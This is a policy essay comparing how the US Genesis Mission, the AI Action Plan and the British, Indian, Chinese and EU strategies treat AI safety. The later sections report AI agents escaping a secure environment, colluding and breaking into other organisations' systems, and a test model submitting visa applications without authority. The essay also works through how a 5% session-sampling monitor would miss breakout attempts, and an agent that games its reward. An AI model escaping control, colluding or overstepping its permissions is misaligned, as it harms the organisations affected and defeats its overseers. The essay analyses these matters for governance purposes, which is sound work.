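A government can hold every AI company to the same safety rule, or it can reward whichever company moves fastest. Ministers often first state their preference in a national strategy. These strategies show declared priorities, which may differ from what officials do under pressure. The Apollo 1 fire happened even though the programme's official goal included the crew's safe return, and engineers may work carefully under a strategy that never mentions safety. But officials cite these strategies when they divide budgets and settle disputes, and staff who want to delay a project for safety reasons have a stronger case if the strategy supports them.

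### The Genesis Mission order

On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), creating a programme in which the US Department of Energy uses AI to speed up scientific research. The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which the department and its laboratories grew out of. A White House press release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), instead names Apollo as the inspiration. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, mentioned both projects, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

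The mission's central task is to build the American Science and Security Platform. It will combine government supercomputers and scientific data with AI models trained for particular sciences, and with AI agents that work with little supervision. The agents are supposed to test hypotheses and automate research. The platform will also include tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing", so AI may direct physical equipment as well as analyse data. The research areas include biotechnology and nuclear energy.

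The order gives the Energy Secretary a series of deadlines.

| Time from signing | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing resources |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
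| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year, then annually | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president |

These deadlines allow some flexibility. The Secretary only has to "seek" to demonstrate the platform by day 270, and only if Congress has provided the money. The work must also be consistent with existing law, so a delay required by safety law would not breach the order. But nothing in the order would justify missing the date because an engineer found a hazard that no law covered.

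The mission also has no end, because the Secretary must update the list of challenges every year to reflect progress, new national needs and the administration's priorities.

### "Safety" and "security" in the order

The order never uses the word "safety". It uses "security" nine times, or 13 counting "cybersecurity". "Risk" appears only twice, both times in the phrase "risk-based" describing security measures. "Align" and related words appear five times, always about keeping agencies or research in line with the government's objectives and never about AI systems.

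The platform's security rules are fairly detailed. It must meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners must follow strict rules on access to data, including export controls, and the Secretary must set "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users.

These rules protect the platform from spies, thieves and saboteurs. They could all work as intended and still not prevent harm from a misaligned AI agent run by a fully vetted scientist. Suppose researchers reward an agent for finding stronger materials, and it learns to exploit a fault in the machine that measures strength. In a materials laboratory the mistake might waste a month, but an agent with a similarly flawed goal in a biotechnology laboratory could make something dangerous.

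The order comes closest to a safety provision in its 240-day review of robotic laboratories. The Secretary must consider the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments. Those standards could include emergency stops or limits on what an agent may make, but the order leaves that decision to the department.

The Federal Register text also lists what the Secretary must report each year:

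- the platform's status and capabilities
- progress in connecting the laboratories
- use of the platform, including by students
- research results, such as publications and prototypes
- partnerships with companies and other outside bodies
- any further powers or support the mission needs

The list does not include accidents, near misses or unexpected behaviour by AI systems. The Secretary could raise them under the last item, but only as a request for help in achieving the mission's objectives. The report goes to the president through the budget director and the White House science adviser, who also provides the mission's "general leadership". Any bad news would therefore pass through someone responsible for the mission's success. The order does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to Congress.

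### America's AI Action Plan

The Genesis order describes itself as part of a wider effort that includes the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan's subject is a race, and its introduction begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It continues, "Just like we won the space race, it is imperative" to win this one.

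"Safety" occurs once in the plan, in the phrase "safety-critical". Judging by that count alone, the plan would seem almost as silent as the Genesis order, but it contains much more about safety under other names. Its authors acknowledge that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They recommend a research programme, led by the military research agency DARPA, on three subjects:

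- *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model, so that people can tell why it behaves as it does.
- *AI control* means methods of keeping a system within limits even if it has the wrong goals.
- *Adversarial robustness* is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone gives it inputs designed to make it fail.

The first two bear directly on AI alignment. The plan justifies funding them on military grounds, arguing that people cannot rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake, so better understanding would let the armed forces use AI more fully. This reason to care about safety can still apply in a race, because an unreliable system fails by the programme's own standards. But it covers only failures that would stop the government from using AI, and a system can pass every military test of reliability and still harm the public.

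The plan also recommends better evaluations, the tests developers and governments use to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The government would publish guidance for agencies, pay for research on measurement and build sites for testing AI systems in realistic settings. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would work with developers to test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, the plan recommends preparing emergency teams to respond "if systems fail".

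None of these recommendations would let anyone stop a company from releasing a model. CAISI would test frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, and the plan does not specify what should happen after a bad result. The biosecurity recommendations, which address the danger from malicious people, are much firmer and would be binding. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

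Other parts of the plan would weaken outside checks. Agencies would look for rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI and revise or repeal them, and would consider a state's AI regulations when awarding some federal funds. Officials would also review whether investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, burdened innovation too much.

Commentators read the plan differently. Axios (2025) reported that it gave industry "the green light to move as rapidly as it wants", in contrast to the previous administration's focus on safety. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed its treatment of interpretability, standards and evaluations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described investment in interpretability, control and robustness as "at the heart" of the plan. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an article from the conservative think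 tank AEI, listed interpretability and model behaviour among the gaps that might need more federal involvement.

ARI's description is too generous, since interpretability, control and robustness share one of the plan's 30 policy headings, and most of the others concern growth, infrastructure or competition with China. But AEI's criticism applies more to the plan's lack of firm commitments than to the subjects it covers. The plan clearly recognises the problem and recommends research on it, but leaves the decision to release a model with the developer.

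By October 2026 the administration was describing the AI race as a race for super intelligence. In the 2025 plan, the White House wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, has a nearly identical sentence with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". It says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and presents Genesis as the flagship science programme. Much of this is probably relabelling, since the site also offers "SI literacy" to schoolchildren. But it still makes a programme for applying AI to science part of a race to build the technology many researchers consider most dangerous.

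### Britain's plan and its revisions

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) uses the language of missions more literally. The Labour government had organised its programme around five national missions, including economic growth. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, called AI potentially the government's "single biggest lever" for achieving them. He recommended "mission-focused" directors who could give large amounts of computing power to promising projects. The foreword warns of falling behind the United States and China, but the plan's goal is prosperity and better public services rather than dominance.

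Clifford listed Britain's leadership on AI safety among its strengths. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, he also recommended that the government keep expanding its AI Safety Institute's work on evaluations and "foundational safety".

Clifford's test for the plan as a whole was whether each element would benefit people "trying to do new and ambitious things". He also judged that the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" were much greater than "the risks from the opposite". Because the opposite of underinvesting is spending too much, he was comparing missed growth with wasted money. He did not weigh either against the chance that an AI system causes serious harm.

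The plan's reporting rule has the same emphasis. Every regulator would publish an annual account of how it had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI in their sector", according to Wiggin, a law firm. A regulator that had prevented an accident by refusing permission would have little to report. The government's response was more ambitious about safety in one respect. Ministers said they intended to make the AI Safety Institute a statutory body and consult on legislation, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. A legal footing would have made the institute harder to abolish, but would not by itself have given it stop authority.

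A year later safety had a more prominent place. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, calls safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation". That wording comes close to incorporated safety, because growth without safety would then not count as success. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, gave a slightly different reason in her foreword, that Britain would succeed only if people had "the confidence this technology is safe". People can be confident in technology that is unsafe, and a government that mainly wants them to adopt AI has a reason to build their confidence faster than it gathers evidence of safety.

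In the progress report, ministers said they had met 38 of the 50 commitments, but Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, found that they had met only half of those on regulation. This shortfall does not prove that ministers had neglected safety in particular, because the unmet commitments were not all protective. One was a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try products that current rules obstruct.

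Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister, then abolished the technology department, one of the institutions behind the plan. In September 2026 ministers admitted that parts of the department had still not been placed elsewhere (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). In October the Treasury announced a new package in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). Its three headline aims were to spread AI's opportunities, expand British companies and "keep UK safe from threats". The last aim sounds more like security than safety, because "threats" usually refers to attackers.

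### India's safety pillar

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). One of its seven pillars, "Safe and Trusted AI", was allocated far less than a seventh of the original budget.

| Part of the mission | Budget (crore rupees) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
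| Start-up finance | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The government set aside five times as much for overheads as for safety, which was allotted about $2.5 million over five years. Part of the gap between safety and computing is reasonable, because chips cost far more than researchers. But doubling the safety budget with money from computing would have cut the computing budget by less than half of one per cent.

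The mission's safety projects have included work on bias, privacy and ways to make a model forget data. In November 2025 the government published guidelines for governing AI. They recommend a national database of AI incidents, which would help people outside a project learn about hazards. They also include the principle of "innovation over restraint" and rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

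### China's AI Plus and its safety framework

China's State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Its targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative focuses more on widespread use of AI than on building the most powerful system, which fits Rendall and colleagues' doubts about a Chinese race to superintelligence.

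The document's passage on safety mentions opaque models, false answers and discrimination. The separate AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, goes further. The revised version covers the danger that people could lose control of AI, but companies do not have to follow the framework. The binding rules are narrower and require providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who pay close attention to political content. Chinese officials can therefore keep a product off the market, although they built that power largely to control what such products tell people.

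Counting mentions of "safety" would be misleading because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Translators have to choose between them, often from context, and their choice can make the same sentence seem to be about accidents or about hostile states.

### Europe's plan and the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mostly about computing power, data, skills and adoption. It includes a €20 billion fund for up to five very large computing centres. Anyone who read only this plan might conclude that Europe gives safety low priority.

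Most of the European Union's safety requirements are in a separate law, the 2024 AI Act. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can fine a developer and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

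That is the clearest example of stop authority in any of these countries' AI rules, but it has two weaknesses. The Commission both enforces these parts of the law and runs the investment plan, so although it is independent of the companies, it has its own interest in Europe's success. The law also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a state programme under pressure from a rival might well place its most dangerous work there.

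Europe's competitive ambitions have already put pressure on part of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. Officials argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The proposal was also part of a campaign to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive. Safety rules adopted before a race intensifies can therefore still change before they take effect.

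### The strategies and the five questions

The table applies the five questions to each strategy, together with the main safety rules that accompany the Chinese and European plans.

| Strategy | Is safety part of success? | Was a standard fixed in advance? | Does an outsider have stop authority? | Is there an allowance for delay? | Do outsiders receive hazard reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis order | No | For security only | No | Only for legal limits or lack of funds | No |
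| US AI Action Plan | Only as reliability for important uses | No, but it supports research on tests | No | No | It encourages sharing of security flaws |
| UK plan and progress report | Yes, as a "precondition" since 2026 | No, but the government funds testing | No | Not specified | Regulators report on innovation |
| IndiaAI Mission | As one of seven pillars | Voluntary guidelines | No | Not specified | Guidelines recommend a database |
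| China's AI Plus and safety framework | As one condition of development | Voluntary for loss of control, binding for public chatbots | The state can refuse to register a chatbot | Not specified | Mainly to the authorities |
| EU AI Continent plan and AI Act | Through the Act | Yes, in law | The Commission, for models on the market | Not specified | Serious incidents go to regulators |

The strategies are weakest on planning for delay. Governments set dates for computing centres, demonstrations and adoption, but did not reserve time or money in case a system turned out to be unsafe. None of the strategies includes an equivalent of Operation Warp Speed's backup vaccine candidates.

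A "no" in the table means that the text does not contain the safeguard, though an agency may have it under another law or adopt it later. A "yes" also deserves caution because nobody has yet tested most of these safeguards against an important deadline.

### Missions and races

A mission needs a goal, but the goal need not involve beating a rival. A government might organise a mission to cut hospital waiting times with AI, for example, and it could learn from another country that did the same. *Race framing*, by contrast, presents a technology as a contest in which a rival's success is one's own defeat. This corresponds to high enmity in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

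The US AI Action Plan presents AI mainly as a race, while India's mission and China's AI Plus focus on domestic goals. The Genesis order combines the two. Britain and the EU set out public benefits but also worry about falling behind. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI race was "far from being over".

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the best-known analysis of this language, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. It may lead developers to take shortcuts on safety, and it discourages the open discussion and cooperation needed to manage AI. If other governments believe it, they may start competing and create a real race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered the dangers of an actual race and of one side winning it. They recommended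 presenting AI instead as a shared project that can benefit every country. They supported their argument with reasoning and examples, but did not measure whether race language changed anyone's behaviour.

*Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie, James Dunham and colleagues at Georgetown University, measured how often AI was described as a competition in more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles using this description grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell because other coverage grew faster. A few dramatic quotations are therefore weak evidence of how common such language is. The study covered articles rather than national strategies, however, and ended before ChatGPT made AI a much larger political subject.

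*Talking AI into Being*, by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compares the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. It finds that all four present AI as an inevitable and hugely disruptive development that demands action, although each country imagines a different future with it. Treating a technology as inevitable can make caution seem pointless even without a named rival. Reading four texts closely is a good way to show how such an argument works, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

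Ethical guidelines for AI give safety much more attention than national strategies do. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) examined 84 sets of guidelines from companies, research bodies and governments, and found that 60 included a principle of avoiding harm, which covered safety and security. Organisations seem willing to endorse safety in ethics documents, which usually have no budget or deadline.

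In the United States, the idea of AI development as a race had spread well before Genesis. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His company benefits when the government sees fast AI development as a national interest, so he is not a neutral source on whether a race exists. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to weaken safety practices and the rules that support them.

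The strategies give that prediction only mixed support. The two American texts name a rival or a race most prominently and have the fewest binding safety provisions. But India's mission has no rival and allocated 0.2% of its budget to safety, while Europe worries about competition and has the strongest law. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of race framing from the effects of law, wealth and political tradition. Europe, for example, strictly regulated many products long before anyone spoke of an AI race. India's case does show that a mission without a rival can still spend little on safety.

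### Did the Genesis order push safety aside?

Trump's officials may have left out the word "safety" because they gave up safety for speed. Alternatively, they may have seen no need to mention it, because Genesis uses AI for science and other laws and agencies deal with the hazards.

Much of the evidence for deliberate neglect comes from the administration's earlier actions. Trump revoked an order by President Joe Biden whose title included the words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" and which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The White House described Biden's order as the beginning of "an onerous regulatory regime". The Genesis order, issued ten months later, left safety out, although officials who had recently removed such a requirement knew that an AI order could cover it.

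The other explanation is right about ordinary laboratory accidents. Department of Energy sites already have binding rules on worker and nuclear safety, which the order did not suspend and did not need to repeat. An independent board also oversees safety at the department's defence nuclear sites, although it can only make recommendations. The order cites the AI Action Plan, which recommends work on interpretability and control, so the order's drafters could reasonably have treated alignment as another programme's job.

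But the drafters did repeat existing rules about security. Federal laboratories already had to protect classified information, obey export controls and follow cybersecurity standards, and the order mentions all three. If existing law was reason enough to leave out safety, the drafters should have left out much of the security section too.

The argument that other laws cover safety also fails for AI alignment, because no American law covered it. Rules on chemicals, radiation and machinery apply whether a person or an AI system directs the experiment, but they do not require anyone to check what goal the system is pursuing. The AI Action Plan only recommends research on that problem. Europe's investment plan could safely say little about dangerous models because the AI Act already covered them, but Genesis had no equivalent law to rely on.

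So the order probably took laboratory safety for granted and gave alignment a lower priority than speed and security. The text doesn't show whether anyone made that choice consciously. If an early draft had a safety clause that someone later deleted, that would be strong evidence that officials set safety aside. If no one proposed such a clause, they may not have thought of AI agents in a laboratory as a new kind of hazard, much as NASA's managers did not think of an unfuelled rocket as dangerous.

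## What governments have done under AI missions

The Genesis order left the Department of Energy to decide whether anyone would check how AI agents behave in its laboratories. The department has since chosen almost 300 projects. Outside the mission, the White House took several steps on AI safety in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems at American companies broke into other organisations' computers.

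### The Genesis Mission's first year

Genesis is far smaller than the programmes that inspired it. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in forms such as computing time and access to their models, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Even if the agencies spent $5 billion in one year, that would be about 0.02% of US GDP, compared with 0.4% for Apollo or the Manhattan Project at their peaks.

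Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. In November a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work in three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting its impact. Officials still expanded its goals, adding aims for quantum technology and a target of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

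Officials running a mission with large goals and a tight budget have a reason to take money from other work. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Resolving the dispute would require spending figures for each research programme. If the reports are right, AI safety research would also be at risk of losing funds, because it is not one of the mission's goals.

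The Department of Energy announced its first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest will spend $60 million over three years using AI to build nuclear facilities faster and more safely, and to run them more cheaply. The project may well make power stations safer, but it is not research on whether AI systems pursue the goals people give them.

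By October there were 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes 12 larger awards totalling $159 million. Nine of these apply AI to fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth metals, enzymes, microchips, particle accelerators and quantum computing. None of the nine is a study of AI safety.

The gap matters, for example, in the accelerator project, where a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop AI that designs particle accelerators and runs them autonomously. Accelerators already have interlocks that cut the beam when, say, someone opens the wrong door, which limits the danger to staff. But an interlock cannot detect that an AI system is pursuing the wrong goal. The July announcement promised research teams AI agents, company models and supercomputers, but mentioned no requirement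 to test how the agents behave.

It is too early to judge the mission's scientific results. In July the department had only selected the teams for negotiations, and it reserved the right to withdraw.

### A new name and a task force

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

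These were real intrusions, but they were also near misses for something worse, because the developers could still regain control. They happened during testing and internal use, so a regulator who examined models only before public release would have been too late to prevent them.

The government's most visible response was an order, signed by President Trump on 29 September, that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the new term covers AI in general. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for systems that vastly exceed human abilities. Unless its drafters define the term, a law on "super intelligence" might now apply to all AI, including spam filters, or only to those far more capable systems, which nobody has built.

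Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

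The Force's first decisions concerned safety more than its stated task would suggest. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". It also assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. One of the Force's first cases was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

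Such a reporting system would fill one of the largest gaps in the Genesis order. But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report. The reports would also go to officials whose main task is to keep America ahead. The Force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

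On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, which fits on one page, commits companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to four layers of control and audit:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
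2. **An internal checking team.** These employees verify that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company brings in an independent body to assess whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

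Unlike the Genesis order, which does not mention alignment, the accord covers it explicitly, including during training. The committee of directors is also a sensible way to keep decision-makers informed. The officials who launched Challenger never heard the engineers' objections, and it is harder to withhold information from a committee that hears directly from auditors.

The outside audit is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor checks whether controls work "as intended" and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's software reviews a random 5% of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking. An auditor could confirm that the software does this perfectly. But if a model tried to break out in three sessions, the software would have about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of reviewing at least one of them.

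The accord has no penalties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that safety advocates said this was not the same as enforceable. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training or postpone a release while it repairs a fault, and none provides information to the government or the public.

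The agreement doesn't limit the speed of AI development either, though concern about speed was one reason for the summit. The summit followed suggestions from technology executives that developers should slow down or risk losing control, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In a poll that month, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

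### Is the accord better than nothing?

Londono (2026) argues for the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute. He sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves questions open. The accord came within weeks of the incidents, whereas Congress might have taken years to pass a law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for governments to turn the measures into law later. A shared promise can also make caution less of a disadvantage for each company, provided that the others keep it.

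Public promises may have some legal force too. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a company that advertised safety controls and did not run them might be breaking existing law. State officials can also sue. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms children.

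Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in his Brookings Institution commentary *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Some evidence for his view emerged on the day of the signing. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, people at OpenAI had noticed the danger, but no one had the power to make executives act.

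The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The government also has political ties to the companies it is relying on. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political group aligned with Trump. This does not prove that the donation influenced the accord, but the question would not have arisen with an independent regulator.

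Wheeler's criticism is stronger. The accord adds useful channels for reporting bad news to executives, but they can still carry on after hearing it. Gan's model, which treats the accord as a set of safety audits, also predicts that it would not slow the race.

### The institutes that test AI for governments

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release, and the two institutes jointly tested several models that year.

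Both governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious crime and threats to national security, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit innovators.

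The British institute continued much of its earlier work after it was renamed. A few months later it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and it still studies how people might lose control of AI. The American name change is harder to separate from policy, because it came after Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety.

The American institute was far smaller than the British one, although most of the leading developers were in the United States. By 2025 Britain's institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the American one in 2024.

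Companies give the institutes access voluntarily. A bad test result can alarm ministers and help a developer improve its safeguards, but it gives the institutes no power over the models.

### Who can stop a release?

Neither institute can stop a release, but in 2026 the US government twice had companies limit access to their models, even without a formal licensing system. It asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed its capabilities, and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July. It had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

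| Body | What it can do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models that developers share | No |
| White House | Asks developers to limit access | In practice, if they comply |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models that developers share | No |
| European Commission | Fines developers, restricts or withdraws models | Yes, by law |
| Chinese authorities | Assess and register many public chatbots | Yes, for those chatbots |
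| Directors' committees under the accord | Oversee controls and repairs | Only if the company lets them |

The two American interventions are the best evidence that a government in a declared race will sometimes accept delay. Officials slowed the country's own leading companies while describing AI as a contest America must win. But both cases concerned security, specifically what hostile people might do with the models. They do not show that the government would hold back a model because its developer could not demonstrate it was aligned.

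The White House also keeps its standard secret. In August 2026 it announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but decided not to publish it, Hiscott and colleagues report. It is reasonable to hide some details, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help people acquire that knowledge. But in 2020 the FDA's published two-month rule for vaccines helped the agency resist the White House because anyone could see whether a trial had met the rule. If officials relax a secret standard before an election or after a rival's breakthrough, outsiders will not know.

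### Promises between governments, and India's budget

Governments have also made promises to each other. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Britain, China, India and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not oblige anyone to hold back a dangerous model.

Even statements of that kind became harder to agree on. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and India signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. British officials said the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

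India announced a safety institute in January 2025, a network of universities and other research bodies. The IndiaAI Mission's safety budget is about half a million dollars a year, while Britain's institute receives more than 100 times as much. India has lower salaries and fewer developers of advanced models to examine, but neither comes close to explaining the difference.

### A government project to build general AI

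None of these programmes is a Manhattan Project for AI. Genesis relies heavily on models from private companies, and those companies decide what to build next. Some people want governments to go much further and run the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves.

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not protect AGI from foreign spies, and that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead for safety work. A congressional advisory commission recommended a similar project that year. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international version, in which a single body would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and its member states would ban such work everywhere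 else.

The safety case for central direction is that it would end racing between companies in the same country. One director could order a pause, whereas a company that pauses today may lose customers to a competitor. A central project could also share safety research that companies now keep from each other, and give inspectors one set of laboratories to watch.

That gain could disappear if the project frightened a foreign rival. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between it and its rival. Suppose the leading American company is 0.02 ahead of another American company, with enmity of 0.2 between them, and 0.1 ahead of a Chinese company, with enmity of 0.5. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.02/0.2, or 0.1, and the foreign rival limits it to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The lower limit applies, so the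 chance of disaster is 90%.

A merger of the American companies would remove the domestic limit, raise safety to 0.2 and reduce the chance of disaster to 80%. But if the Chinese government saw the merged project as a weapons programme and enmity rose to 1, the limit would fall back to 0.1 and the merger would not have improved safety. A Chinese crash programme that halved the American lead would have the same effect. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the safety benefit of a merger depends on the reaction abroad. Katzke and Futerman think that reaction could include sabotage or even an attack.

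State control also makes hazards easier to hide. People living near the Trinity test site and villagers on the Techa river did not know what they were exposed to, because their governments had classified the information. A company's engineers can complain to a regulator or a reporter about a commercial product, but the same complaint about a secret state project could be a crime. The government would also own the system it was supposed to regulate, much as the Soviet state both built and certified the Tu-144.

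The research organisation Forethought argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate so much power in a few hands. Officials who controlled the only AGI would need less cooperation from soldiers, civil servants and voters, whose ability to refuse is an important check on a government.

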